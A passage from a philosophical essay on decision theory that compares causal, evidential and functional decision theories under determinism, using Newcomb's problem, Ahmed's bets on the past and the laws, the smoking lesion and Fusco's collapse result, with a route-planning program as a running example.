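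We should be careful about counting examples like this as evidence of fruitfulness. Carnap wanted general truths, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a good candidate, which is that FDT does at least as well as any rival on every fair problem. A fair problem is roughly one whose outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. They know of no counterexample, but they do not have a precise definition of fairness, so nobody can yet prove the claim. It is also hard to use such results to choose between theories of counterfactuals, because any claim about what an agent would have earned with a different theory is itself a counterfactual.

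### Similar in which respects?

The grades for similarity would look very different if we counted cases instead of features. Carnap required only that we can use the successor in most cases where people used the old concept. Yudkowsky and Soares show that CDT, EDT and FDT agree whenever everything correlated with an act is something the act causes. This is roughly true when we choose between tea and coffee, or between two roads. If the great majority of decisions are like this, all the theories pass Carnap's test about equally well, and the choice between them depends on the other three criteria. EDT then looks best to someone who wants exactness and simplicity now, and FDT or UDT looks best to someone who cares most about fruitfulness and is willing to wait for the missing parts.

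Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept that the exceptions are so rare. They imagine ten people who must each pay $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. CDT agents who know that the others also follow CDT stay at home, unless they are already convinced that the others will vote. FDT agents recognize that they are all reasoning in the same way, and they vote. If ordinary life is full of decisions like this, the theories often disagree, and we have to ask which of them gives the verdicts people would have given before hearing of any theory. People do vote, but they also take both boxes, so their habits don't clearly favor either theory.

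Someone who agrees with Strawson would say that counting cases misses the point anyway. A successor could give the right verdict about tea and coffee and still leave out whatever made us interested in choice. We would then have to decide which features matter most, and the ranking changes with the answer:

- CDT is the closest successor if the past must stay fixed and our control must end with our own bodies and their effects.
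- EDT is the closest if the imagined worlds must obey the laws and contain no contradictions.
- FDT is the closest if accurate predictors must stay accurate in the imagined worlds and an act must not count as good or bad merely because it is a symptom of something. CDT fails the first of these conditions and EDT the second.
- UDT is the closest if it must always make sense to carry out a plan that was the best one when we made it.

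All of these are recognizable parts of how people think about choice. Counting how many of them each theory keeps would be a mistake, because the list could easily be longer, and we could make almost any theory win by describing one feature it keeps in two different ways. Prinzing's test, whether the successor serves the old concept's function, is better because it gives us a reason to include some features and leave out others. A fixed past is useful for working out what our movements bring about, so we should miss it there, but it is much less clear why we should keep it when designing a program that will meet copies of itself.

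Carnap's first stage could help more here than his four criteria. A person who asks "What if I cooperate?" might want to know what cooperating would cause, what to expect on learning that she will cooperate, or how things would go if everyone who reasons as she does cooperated. These questions have different answers in the case of the agent and her twin. Unless we say which one we are asking, two people can propose good successors to the concept of choice and accuse each other of changing the subject.

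## The case that determinism leaves nothing to repair

A simple reply to Leong is that people who call two options open do not mean that their choice is undetermined. They may mean something that is also true of a deterministic machine. If so, the ordinary concept of choice never depended on the old picture of the world, and physics gives us no reason to change it.

### "Could" as a label in a search

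Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, explains the word "could" by describing how early planning programs worked. A programmer specified a starting state, a goal and a set of actions that turned one state into another. In one simple method, forward chaining, the program kept a list of states it knew how to reach. The list began with the starting state and grew as the program worked out where each action led.

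Suppose the delivery firm's program plans a route from the depot to a customer in this way.

| Step | From | Action | Newly reachable | Minutes from the depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | depot | take the north road | bridge | 40 |
| 2 | depot | take the south road | market | 55 |
| 3 | bridge | cross the river | customer | 50 |
| 4 | market | drive through town | customer, by a second route | 60 |

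The program prints "north" because the north route is faster. To determine this, it had to label the market "reachable", even though its code would never send the van there given this morning's traffic figures.

On Yudkowsky's account, "the van could go to the market" means that some chain of available actions leads there, not that the laws of nature leave the outcome open. A planning program labels its own actions as available from the start, because otherwise it would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky thinks that human brains do something similar by instinct, and that the feeling that we could do something is what this label feels like from the inside. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they conclude that every action but one should be labelled impossible, which contradicts the feeling. He thinks they are mistaking a feature of their planning for a feature of the world, as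 they would if they thought that a coin hidden under a cup was itself half heads and half tails.

A person who is not suicidal can truthfully say that she could jump off a cliff if she wanted to, and also that it is physically impossible that she will. The laws rule out her wanting to jump, but they would not stop her from jumping if she wanted to. Yudkowsky warns that "could" can also express probability. "I could have a heart attack at any time" means that a heart attack has a small probability, not that I can bring one about whenever I like.

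Yudkowsky's account explains well why a deterministic program has to examine options it will not take, and in what sense those options are open. But a search also requires information about where each action leads, which his account does not provide. In the route planner, the firm supplied that information. The five-and-ten agent could label both bills "reachable" and still assign a payoff of zero to the $10 bill.

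### Alternatives relative to a description

Another way to keep the ordinary concept is to say that options are open relative to a description of the world that leaves some things out. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, attribute a view like this to James Joyce and illustrate it with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. If you divide the possibilities into rain and no rain, you can take the umbrella or leave it in either case. But the possibility "it rains, and the laws determine that you take the umbrella" leaves you only one act. Joyce says that someone who reasons with possibilities like that is engaged in "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one", since they are predicting what they will do instead of deciding.

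This view needs a reason for leaving our own choice out of the description. Perhaps we have to leave it out because we can't know it in advance. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* argues that no program can in general work out its own output before it finishes. If a program had a subroutine that predicted its output, someone could write the program to run the subroutine and then do the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

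The essay's author no longer endorses it, and a reader's comment identifies a gap in its argument. The argument shows that no single method can predict every program, but many particular programs are still easy to predict. The delivery firm's programmers can predict their program by running it twice. An agent might also learn what it is going to do by studying its own code, which is how the trouble starts in the five-and-ten problem. The chicken rule can prevent this, but then the agent doesn't know what it will do because its designers arranged it that way.

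### A device that defies predictions

In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and could therefore predict the whole future. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) asks what would happen if this intelligence had to reveal its predictions to a box with a red light and a green one. The box flashes red if told it will flash green, and green if told it will flash red. Such a box is easy to build and completely deterministic.

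If the intelligence is part of the same universe and the box receives its prediction, the prediction will be wrong however much the intelligence knows and however fast it thinks. The prediction is one of the causes of the flash, so the intelligence would first have to predict its own prediction, and as soon as it did, it would have to change it. The intelligence can avoid this difficulty by keeping the prediction from the box.

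This seems to conflict with determinism, which was supposed to make a correct prediction possible. Ismael replies that only the total state of the world determines what happens next. In a universe that obeys Newton's laws, any list of past events fits into one lawful history that ends with a red flash and another that ends with a green one, because something that is not on the list could interfere. An observer inside the universe can add to the list forever without learning that it is complete.

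Relativity makes this limit more precise. Light travels about 30,000 kilometers in a tenth of a second, so what happens in your brain a tenth of a second from now could depend on what is happening anywhere within that distance. No signal from those events can have reached you yet. Ismael concludes that the standard deterministic theories imply that the state of the whole universe determines its whole future, but not that the events in your causal past have already determined what you will do next. If she is right, the ordinary belief that nothing has yet settled our choices is closer to the truth than Leong allows.

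But Leong's argument concerns the state of the brain at the moment of decision. Events thousands of kilometers away could in principle interrupt you in the next tenth of a second, but they almost never affect whether you choose tea or coffee. So for practical purposes, your brain state may still allow only one choice.

Ismael's box also poses no problem for the predictor in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, because she keeps her prediction secret. In the version with two transparent boxes, an agent can infer the prediction from the contents. Suppose an agent takes both boxes when it sees the million and only B when B is empty. Like Ismael's box, it does the opposite of what was predicted, so no predictor who follows the rules can be right about it. A perfect predictor is possible in that version only if she never meets such an agent.

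Ismael also describes a predictor that is asked what answer it is about to display. Whatever it displays will be correct, so it is free to pick any answer. Deciding seems similar. If you conclude that you will have tea, and you have tea because you concluded it, you did not need evidence that you would have it. This gives a deterministic agent another kind of freedom, though the agent still has to compare tea with coffee.

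### Breaking the laws or changing the past

Comparing tea with coffee again raises the conflict between a fixed past and fixed laws. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) states this conflict as four plausible claims that cannot all be true. Suppose that the laws are deterministic and you had tea.

1. If you had not had tea, no law of nature would have been broken.
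2. If you had not had tea, the universe would have begun in the same state.
3. If you had not had tea, at least one thing that is in fact true would have been false.
4. If two things would have been true, then anything that has to be true given both of them would have been true as well.

Any possible world that begins as ours did and never breaks our laws is exactly like ours. So if the first two claims are true, the fourth implies that everything would have been the same if you had not had tea, which contradicts the third. Giving up the third claim would be worst, because nothing would then depend on what anyone chose. Gallow adds that this would also undermine scientific explanations, since many of them describe how one thing would have differed if another had been different.

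David Lewis gave up the first claim. On his account, a small miracle breaks one of our laws in the closest world where you have coffee, and events there follow our laws again afterwards. *Causal Decision Theory is false* illustrates this with Richard Nixon and the button on his washing machine. Suppose Nixon did not press the button. To work out what would have happened if he had, we imagine that one neuron fired that in fact did not, that he then pressed the button, and that his shirts were clean an hour later.

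This is a convenient way to find out what pressing a button does, because everything before the press stays the same and everything after it works normally. But it makes the laws depend on trivial choices. Gallow points out that, on this view, if you had decided not to read his paper, the fundamental laws of physics would have been different. Dorr avoids this by giving up the second claim, and so has to say that if you had decided not to read it, the universe would have begun slightly differently.

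### Ahmed's two bets

These oddities in the way we talk seem to lead CDT to bad advice in two bets that Ahmed presents in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. One is Suzie's bet on the past. In the careful version, she raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she lowers her hand.

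As before, Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if not, while Bet 2 wins $1 or loses $10. If Suzie uses Lewis's counterfactuals, her choice makes no difference to what happened 10 million years before Christ, so she gives P the same probability, *p*, whichever bet she imagines taking. The expected payoffs are

Bet 1: 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1

Bet 2: *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

Bet 1 is $9 better for every value of *p*, but it always loses $1 if determinism is true. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment compares taking Bet 1 to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

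In the bet on the laws, a scientist is almost certain that a deterministic system of laws, L, is true. She has to endorse or deny L at the end of a paper and cares only about being right.

| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse L | 1 | 0 |
| Deny L | 0 | 1 |

She should obviously endorse L, but on Lewis's account of counterfactuals CDT does not recommend this. Suppose first that L is true and she endorses it, so she is right. If she had denied it, a small miracle would have made L false, and she would still have been right. If instead L is true and she denies it, she is wrong. If she had endorsed it, a miracle would have made L false, and she would still have been wrong. So when L is true, both acts have the same payoff. If L would have been false whatever she did, denying it is better.

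Suppose she is 99% sure of L, and that, if L is true, she will endorse it with probability *r*. Endorsing L then has an expected value of 0.99*r* and denying it 0.99*r* + 0.01, so according to CDT, she should deny a theory she is 99% sure is true.

Dorr's counterfactuals avoid both results. *Fixing the Past and the Laws* notes that a version of CDT that uses them recommends the choices Ahmed prefers. But Gallow gives a variant that defeats this version too. In it, you are certain that the universe began in a particular state, *c*, and must take one of two bets.

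| | The universe began in state *c* | It began in some other state |
|---|---|---|
| Bet *a* | $10 | $0 |
| Bet *b* | $1 | $11 |

You should take Bet *a* and collect $10. But on Dorr's account, if you take *a*, then had you taken *b*, the universe would have begun in another state and you would have won $11. If you take *b* and win $1, then had you taken *a*, you would have won nothing. So *b* looks $1 better whichever bet you take. A causal decision theorist who switches from holding the past fixed to holding the laws fixed will lose money on a different bet.

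### Are these decisions at all?

Ahmed concludes that CDT is false and prefers EDT. Some causal decision theorists have replied that the bets are not real decisions, so a theory of choice need not cover them. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that a consistent agent cannot think both acts are open in such a case. Sandgren and Williamson object that this reasoning would apply to every decision in a deterministic world, including the one about the umbrella.

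Joyce's version is more careful. When we decide whether to take an umbrella, we can leave the causes of our choice out of the description, because we care about the weather and not about those causes. Suzie can't leave them out, because her winnings depend on them, so Joyce concludes that she is not facing a choice.

Sandgren and Williamson answer with a bet that depends on three deterministic hypotheses. The first implies that you will take option 2, and the other two imply that you will take option 1.

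| | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Third hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| Option 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Barbara is nearly certain of the second hypothesis, and Ian is nearly certain of the third. If they took option 1, Barbara would probably lose 100 and Ian would probably win 200. It would seem strange to have no advice for either of them, or the same advice for both. They would still want to know which option to take, even if we agreed not to call what they are doing "deciding".

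### Rules that favor the sensible bets

Gallow's solution is to give up his fourth claim and keep the other three. He evaluates counterfactuals with a causal model, a set of equations that specify what influences what. In the bet on state *c*, your winnings depend on which bet you take and on how the universe began, but neither influences the other. To find what would have happened if you had taken *b*, we change the bet, leave alone everything it does not influence, and recalculate the winnings. The universe still began in state *c*, so you would have won $1. By this method, *a* is $9 better than *b*, and betting on the laws is also the better choice.

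Anyone can write down a model in which cutting one's toenails decides an election, so Gallow also needs a theory of which models are correct. On his view, the things that would have been true if you had chosen differently cannot all be true in one possible world, because there is no possible world in which you take the other bet, the laws hold and the universe begins in the same state. This may not matter to an agent that only wants to know its winnings, but it means giving up the idea that we choose by imagining a complete world for each option.

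Sandgren and Williamson accept Lewis's counterfactuals but tell the agent to ignore some of them. They describe Simone, who is 99% sure of a proposition H about the past and knows that H and the laws together determine that she will not bet on it. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. CDT values betting at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. But if she bets, H must be false, so she will lose $10.

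On their view, it is probably true that Simone would win the car if she bet, but this is irrelevant because she could win only if a law were broken, and hoping for that is wishful thinking. In their *selective* causal decision theory, the agent excludes each outcome it knows would break a law, rescales the remaining probabilities for each act so that they add up to one, and then calculates as usual. Betting is then worth −$10 to Simone and refusing is worth nothing, so she refuses. For Suzie, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent still takes both boxes, because a predictor can make a mistake without breaking any law.

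Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the theory can recommend two boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem, and copies do seem to pose a problem for it. Suppose a program knows it is playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy with the same inputs. Both machines are deterministic, so they could give different outputs only if a law of nature were broken. The program should therefore rule out both outcomes in which their moves differ, which leaves payoffs of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The theory was designed to save CDT, but it then agrees with FDT about copies.

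If the program gives only a 99% probability that a mismatch would break a law, the advice depends on how high that probability must be before the program rules out an outcome. Sandgren and Williamson discuss requiring certainty and setting a threshold, but don't choose between them. If they require certainty, a tiny doubt can reverse the advice. But anyone who sets a threshold has to explain why it should be, say, 99% and not 98.99%.

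Selective causal decision theory alone also does not handle the bet on the laws. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, by the same two philosophers, handles it by allowing the closest world to be an impossible one, where our past and our laws hold but the agent does something they rule out. The two philosophers require the impossibility to be as small and local as possible, so that such worlds remain useful. The scientist then endorses L, because L stays true whatever she imagines writing.

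Kment makes a larger change by denying that we should choose an act for what it causes. In his example, you and Mary each have a button. If you press yours, a government department will improve the world tomorrow. If you don't, Mary will certainly press hers later, with the same result. Pressing your button would cause the improvement, but if you care only that the improvement happens, you have no reason to press.

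Kment instead proposes that we hold fixed every fact that our decision does not causally affect, including the laws, and evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. Bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws only if P is false, so Suzie should expect to lose $1 if she takes it and to win $1 if she takes Bet 2. In general, the agent should evaluate options by EDT on the assumption that facts outside its influence determine its act, evaluate them by CDT on the assumption that they do not, and take a weighted average of the two evaluations.

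In Newcomb's problem, EDT values one box at $979,000 more than two, while CDT values two boxes at only $1,000 more than one. If the predictor is equally reliable on both assumptions and the weights are the same for both options, the agent should therefore take one box once the weight on EDT exceeds about 0.1%. Kment accepts that his view disagrees with CDT about some versions of the problem. He has to restrict the main argument for taking both boxes, which is the principle that we should take an option if it is better whatever the facts outside our influence are.

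### "If" in context

McNamara (2024), in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, proposes that CDT is fine and that the mistake was to give "if" one fixed meaning. He uses an old example that asks whether Julius Caesar would have used nuclear weapons or catapults if he had fought in Korea. Either answer can be right, depending on whether we are talking about modern weapons or Roman ones. McNamara thinks the question under discussion determines what we hold fixed, as long as our act does not influence the answer to that question.

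The scientist's question is whether L is true. If she holds the answer fixed, endorsing L is worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box. Holding that amount fixed, the agent takes both boxes. McNamara's condition excludes the question a one-boxer might suggest instead, whether the predictor was right, because taking a different number of boxes would affect the answer.

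Suzie's case is harder because two questions are suitable. If she asks whether P is true, Bet 1 is $9 better, as before. If she asks whether the deterministic laws hold, and is almost certain they do, she should expect to lose $1 on Bet 1 and win $1 on Bet 2. McNamara adds a rule for combining competing questions, so that the theory recommends the sensible bet.

Of these proposals, this one fits best with the idea that the ordinary concept is intact. We seem to change what we hold fixed from one conversation to the next without noticing, and we rarely get confused. But the proposal is less helpful to someone writing the program, because the two questions lead to opposite bets and the programmer still needs to know which one to use.

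In a reply to Elga's proof, Fusco tries to change less. Elga gives the agent the same probabilities in both of his problems. But someone who expects to raise her hand to endorse the laws should think that the world of 1900 was such as to make her raise it. If she expects to keep her hand down in the other problem, she should think that the world of 1900 was such as to make her keep it down. Fusco emphasizes that what CDT recommends can depend on what the agent expects to do. On this view, an agent's opinion about 1900 can change with the payoffs on offer today, because the payoffs are evidence about what she will do, and what she will do is evidence about 1900.

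### Refinement or repair?

The best evidence that the ordinary concept is intact is that most people find these bets easy. Nobody needs a theory of counterfactuals to see that the scientist should endorse L, and people were making choices long before CDT was developed in the 1970s. If ordinary thinking gives the right answers and a formal theory doesn't, it is natural to conclude that the theory is wrong.

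Gallow and McNamara largely take this approach. They keep CDT's rule for choosing and change the account of what counterfactuals mean, partly because the new account better fits what people say. Sandgren and Williamson's selective theory and Kment's theory change the rule itself. These changes repair CDT, so someone who has never heard of CDT has nothing to repair.

However, some causal decision theorists think Simone should take her bet, for the same reason that they take both boxes, and Elga says that people who like CDT are under some pressure to agree. The proposals also disagree outside Ahmed's cases, since Kment's rule can recommend one box where McNamara's recommends two. If both rules only described a concept we already share, at least one would be wrong about it, and it is hard to see what fact about our ordinary use of "if" would show which.

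Elga's proof adds to this doubt by implying that no single way of supposing an act yields both of the verdicts that attract causal decision theorists. Those verdicts fit two explanations. Perhaps the concept is flexible, and we switch between several ways of supposing, each of which works well where we use it. Or perhaps we follow rules that contradict each other, as with Scharp's red tables, and had not noticed because nobody offers us bets on the distant past.

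It hardly matters which is true when a person is choosing between tea and coffee, but if a program needs an explicit rule, somebody has to decide which of Gallow's four claims to give up, or which counterfactuals to ignore. Ordinary thinking doesn't settle this, so it is incomplete even if it contains no mistake.

### Quantum chance

Leong argues that quantum randomness does not solve the problem, because randomness is not the free will of our naive picture, which *Decisions* calls libertarian. Quantum mechanics, as physicists usually present it, gives only the probabilities of what will happen next, so the past and the laws might allow you to have either tea or coffee. Suppose you will have coffee if a certain atom in your brain decays in the next second, and tea if it does not. Two futures are then possible, but you don't choose between them, any more than you choose the winning numbers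 in a lottery. Yudkowsky similarly argues that someone who decided at random would hardly be in control, and that you need a lawful world to determine your own decision.

This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that chance will restore the naive kind of freedom, but it does not show that chance is irrelevant to Leong's argument. That argument relied on the claim that each state of the brain allows only one choice. If the claim is false, his three beliefs no longer contradict each other, and we can imagine you having coffee without imagining a broken law or a different past. In Kment's theory, unless causes work backwards in time, all of an agent's options can be compatible with the past and the laws only if the world is not deterministic. His rule agrees with CDT for an agent who is certain that nothing outside its influence determines its act.

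How much this helps depends on how much chance the decision involves. The delivery firm bought hardware that gives the same output every time. Even if quantum effects give the program one chance in a trillion of printing "south" this morning, it can do so without breaking the laws of nature only if a circuit fails. When the firm asks how long the south road would have taken, it is not asking about a van with a broken computer, so it still needs some reason to leave the fault out.

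## The case for deciding without counterfactuals

If the delivery firm's program could not have printed "south" this morning, perhaps we should stop asking what would have happened if it had. Some philosophers think that an agent can choose well without answering any such question. If they are right, decision theory can drop the concept of what would happen if we chose differently, and there is no need to repair it.

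EDT is the best-developed theory of how to decide without counterfactuals. Until an EDT agent decides, any of its options might be the one it will actually take, so it doesn't have to imagine a world it knows isn't the actual one. It also doesn't have to choose between imagining a different past and imagining a broken law of nature, because it only considers what its act is evidence of.

### Jeffrey and Ahmed

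Richard Jeffrey set out EDT in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, and concludes that she shouldn't study. She ignores that studying makes her more likely to pass. Jeffrey's rule takes this into account by weighting each result by its probability given the act. Suppose that passing is worth 10 to her and an evening off is worth 1, and that she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 30% chance if she doesn't. The rule then favors studying, which has an expected value of 9, over taking the evening off, which has an expected value of 4.

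The rule gives the right advice without using the fact that studying causes people to pass. Jeffrey left causal relations out to keep his theory simple. Philosophers disagree about what causation is and how to evaluate counterfactuals, so a theory that needs only the agent's beliefs and desires depends on fewer disputed claims.

Arif Ahmed, whose bets on the past and the laws are awkward for CDT, is EDT's best-known recent defender. One of his examples suggests that EDT makes fewer mistakes than its critics think. You wake up, find that all your clocks have stopped, and wonder whether to run to work. People who run to work are usually late already, but most of them are running because they have seen a clock. You know that you haven't, so your running gives you no new evidence about the time.

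Ahmed also thinks that Newcomb's problem is science fiction and "never has faced and never will face any real person". Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, disagrees. With the usual amounts of money, EDT recommends taking one box if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. Neal argues that a predictor could reach that accuracy with ordinary statistics about people's histories, though nobody is likely to pay for the experiment. He thinks that taking both boxes is clearly right in such a case. If so, EDT and CDT disagree about a case that could really happen, and EDT gets it wrong.

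### The smoking lesion in numbers

Critics of EDT more often use the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people have the lesion, and that they all get cancer and nobody else does. The lesion affects smoking only by giving people a craving for cigarettes.

| | Craving, smokes | Craving, abstains | No craving, smokes | No craving, abstains |
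|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 360 | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| No lesion | 40 | 10 | 90 | 360 |

As before, smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Consider an agent that knows these figures but doesn't know whether it has a craving. Of the 500 smokers, 130 escape cancer, and of the 500 people who abstain, 370 do. The agent therefore calculates

Smoking: 0.26 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $261,000

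Abstaining: 0.74 × $1,000,000 = $740,000

An EDT agent abstains from smoking, although abstaining doesn't protect anyone. A CDT agent assigns a 50% probability to having the lesion whether or not it smokes, so it values smoking at $501,000 and abstaining at $500,000.

Now suppose that the EDT agent notices a craving. Among people with a craving, 90% have the lesion, whether they smoke (360 of 400) or abstain (90 of 100). Once the agent knows about the craving, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion. Smoking is now worth $101,000 and abstaining $100,000. If the agent notices that it has no craving, the values are $901,000 and $900,000. It should smoke in either case, as CDT recommends.

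Philosophers call this reply the tickle defense, because the agent can feel the inclination that provides the evidence. Ellery Eells generalized it in the early 1980s. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains that he believed a common cause could affect an agent's acts only through its beliefs and desires. If so, an agent that knows its beliefs and desires already has the evidence that its act would supply, even if it feels no particular urge.

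This requires a lot of self-knowledge. David Lewis objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, and that a theory of rational choice should apply to them too. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know its beliefs and desires but not how they produce its choice, so it could still learn something from choosing. But the ignorance that EDT's critics must assume can also be strange. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares formalize, the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking, so the agent would have to work out how much smoking is worth to it without knowing whether it likes to smoke.

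Perhaps an agent that feels the craving isn't facing the problem philosophers had in mind. Neal defines Newcomb's problem to include a similar condition, that nothing the participants know, including how their deliberations are going, may change the probability that the predictor is right given their choice. By this standard, the tickle defense suggests that people who know themselves well will seldom face such problems, but it does not solve them.

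The defense is also a problem for anyone who likes EDT because it wins the million. If you know the beliefs and desires on which the predictor based her prediction, you learn nothing more about that prediction from your choice, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Eells accepted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Simon Huttegger's finding that the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more than the agent about how the agent makes decisions. So someone who wants EDT to recommend smoking in one problem and taking one box in the other has to assume that agents know themselves well in the first and less well than the predictor in the second. That may be true of people, who notice their cravings more easily than they can explain their reasoning, but EDT's advice then depends on a fact about psychology.

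### An act the agent is certain not to take

An agent can also know too much about itself for EDT to work. Suppose that everyone with a craving smokes. The column for people who have a craving and abstain is then empty, so an agent with a craving can't use the table to work out what to expect if it abstains. The five-and-ten agent ran into the same division by zero.

A defender of EDT can answer that an agent that is still deliberating isn't certain what it will do. Isaac Levi thought that agents should not assign probabilities to their own acts while they deliberate, and he rejected both EDT and James Joyce's version of CDT for allowing it. Joyce replied that agents may assign such probabilities, but that CDT doesn't need them. He also holds that an agent who regards herself as free need not base her beliefs about what she will do on the evidence she had beforehand. This would let an EDT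 agent, which does need these probabilities, keep them above zero for all its options. It would not guarantee sensible expectations, as we saw with the agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits.

Another solution is to treat conditional probability as basic, as Karl Popper did, so that it can have a value even when the condition has probability zero. But then the agent's other probabilities don't determine that value. Someone has to decide what the agent should expect if it does what it is certain not to do, and this is very close to the question EDT was supposed to let us drop.

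EDT is also little help in evaluating a choice once it is over. Suppose you bet on heads and the coin lands tails. You would naturally say that you would have won if you had bet on tails. An EDT agent now knows that it bet on heads, so it can't condition on having bet on tails. It can go back to its earlier probabilities, but these give a bet on tails only a 50% chance of winning. To conclude that it would have won, it has to add the fact that the coin landed tails and leave out the fact that it bet on heads. When we evaluate a counterfactual, we decide which facts to keep in just this way. The agent may not need the answer for its next bet, since it can learn about the coin without it. But people do use such answers when they regret a decision or blame someone for one, so we would still have reasons to keep counterfactuals even if we dropped them from the theory of choice.

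### Fusco's collapse result

In one respect, CDT and EDT are closer than they look. Allan Gibbard and William Harper stated CDT in terms of counterfactuals in 1978. Their agent weights each outcome by the probability that it would come about if the agent performed the act. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, compares three probabilities that seem to be different. In Newcomb's problem, they are

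- the probability that box B is full, given that you take one box
- the probability that B would be full if you took one box
- the probability of that same counterfactual, given that you take one box.

EDT uses the first and CDT uses the second. In 2007, Andy Egan argued for the third. In his example, Mary wonders whether to shoot a dictator, but she would rather not shoot than shoot and miss. She knows of a brain lesion that makes people murderous and gives them bad aim. She doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she probably doesn't have the lesion and would hit him. According to CDT, she should therefore shoot. But if she learned that she was shooting, she would conclude that she probably has the lesion and would miss. Egan thinks she should rely on the opinion of her aim that she would have then, and so should not shoot. He still accepts CDT's recommendation to take both boxes in Newcomb's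 problem.

Fusco shows that the third probability is equal to the first. The proof extends a result in Gibbard and Harper's paper. Write *a* > *s* for "if *a* were done, *s* would be the case". The proof assumes that if you actually do *a*, then *a* > *s* is true exactly when *s* is true. For example, if you strike a match and it lights, it is true that it would light if you struck it, and if you strike it and it doesn't light, this is false. It follows that "*a* and *a* > *s*" is true in exactly the same situations as "*a* and *s*", so

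P(*a* > *s* | *a*) = P(*a* and *a* > *s*) / P(*a*) = P(*a* and *s*) / P(*a*) = P(*s* | *a*)

Suppose you think you are equally likely to take one box or both, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Your probability that B is full is then 0.5. Your choice doesn't affect its contents, so CDT also gives probability 0.5 to "if I took one box, B would be full". Given that you do take one box, the probability of this counterfactual rises to 0.99, which is the number EDT uses.

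Egan's proposal was supposed to lie between CDT and EDT, but on these assumptions it gives the same advice as EDT and recommends taking one box. In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst makes the related argument that followers of Gibbard and Harper must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears or stop explaining CDT in terms of counterfactuals.

One can reject the assumptions. Gibbard and Harper derived the principle about the match partly from the idea that, for any act and outcome, either the outcome would follow or it would not. This is doubtful when chance is involved. If nobody tosses a fair coin, it seems wrong to say either that it would have landed heads or that it would have landed tails. Lewis therefore used counterfactuals about chances, such as "if I tossed the coin, the chance of heads would be one half", but Fusco shows that the collapse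 happens with these too.

The argument also assumes that agents should update on their own acts in the usual way, by replacing the probability of each proposition with its probability given the act. Fusco would prefer to replace this rule with one that uses counterfactuals about chances. On her rule, if you are certain that your act would give some outcome a 10% chance, you should assign that outcome probability 0.1 once you have acted. She does not regard the collapse as a victory for EDT, and her later *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends CDT.

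The result leaves the main contrast between the theories in place, because CDT uses the probability of 0.5, not the later 0.99. It also applies only to counterfactuals about the act the agent is assumed to perform. Given that you take one box, the probability that B would have been full if you had taken both is also 0.99, which is why causal decision theorists say that people who take one box leave $1,000 behind. EDT instead uses the probability that B is full given that you take both, which is 0.01. So counterfactuals add something to conditional probabilities only when we compare the option an agent takes with one the agent doesn't take, and people disagree about that comparison.

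### Russell and Cartwright on causes

The closest precedent for dropping counterfactuals is Bertrand Russell's attempt to drop causes. In *On the Notion of Cause*, Russell (1912) called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" and wanted philosophers to stop using the word "cause". He noted that the word never occurs in advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy.

Suppose we say that putting a penny in a slot machine causes a ticket to come out. The ticket takes a moment to arrive, and an earthquake could upset the machine in the meantime. If we include in the cause the absence of earthquakes and of everything else that might interfere, the cause will cover so much of the world that it will probably never occur again, and a law about it would be useless. Astronomers use equations instead. Given the positions and velocities of the planets at one moment, they can calculate the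 positions at any earlier or later moment. Nothing in the equations is a cause or an effect, and the future determines the past in the same sense as the past determines the future.

Russell applied this to the belief that we can change the future but not the past. He argued that our present wishes depend on the past, so if they were different, the past would have been different too. Dorr says much the same about counterfactuals in a deterministic world.

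*Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, Price's lecture for the centenary of Russell's paper, extends Russell's criticism to counterfactuals. If the lights had failed at the start of the lecture, we expect that later events would have been different but earlier ones would not. Nothing in Russell's physics accounts for this difference. Yet Price thinks it wildly unrealistic to do without such judgments.

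The best-known reply to Russell is Cartwright's *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979). TIAA, a company that insured college teachers, had written to her that its policyholders live longer on average than customers of ordinary insurers, but that it wouldn't be true to say that she would live longer if she bought a policy. Her other example was the French canal builders, who discovered that spraying oil on swamps helps to stop malaria and that burying contaminated blankets does not. Cartwright argued that the difference between effective and ineffective strategies is objective, and that correlations alone don't reveal it.

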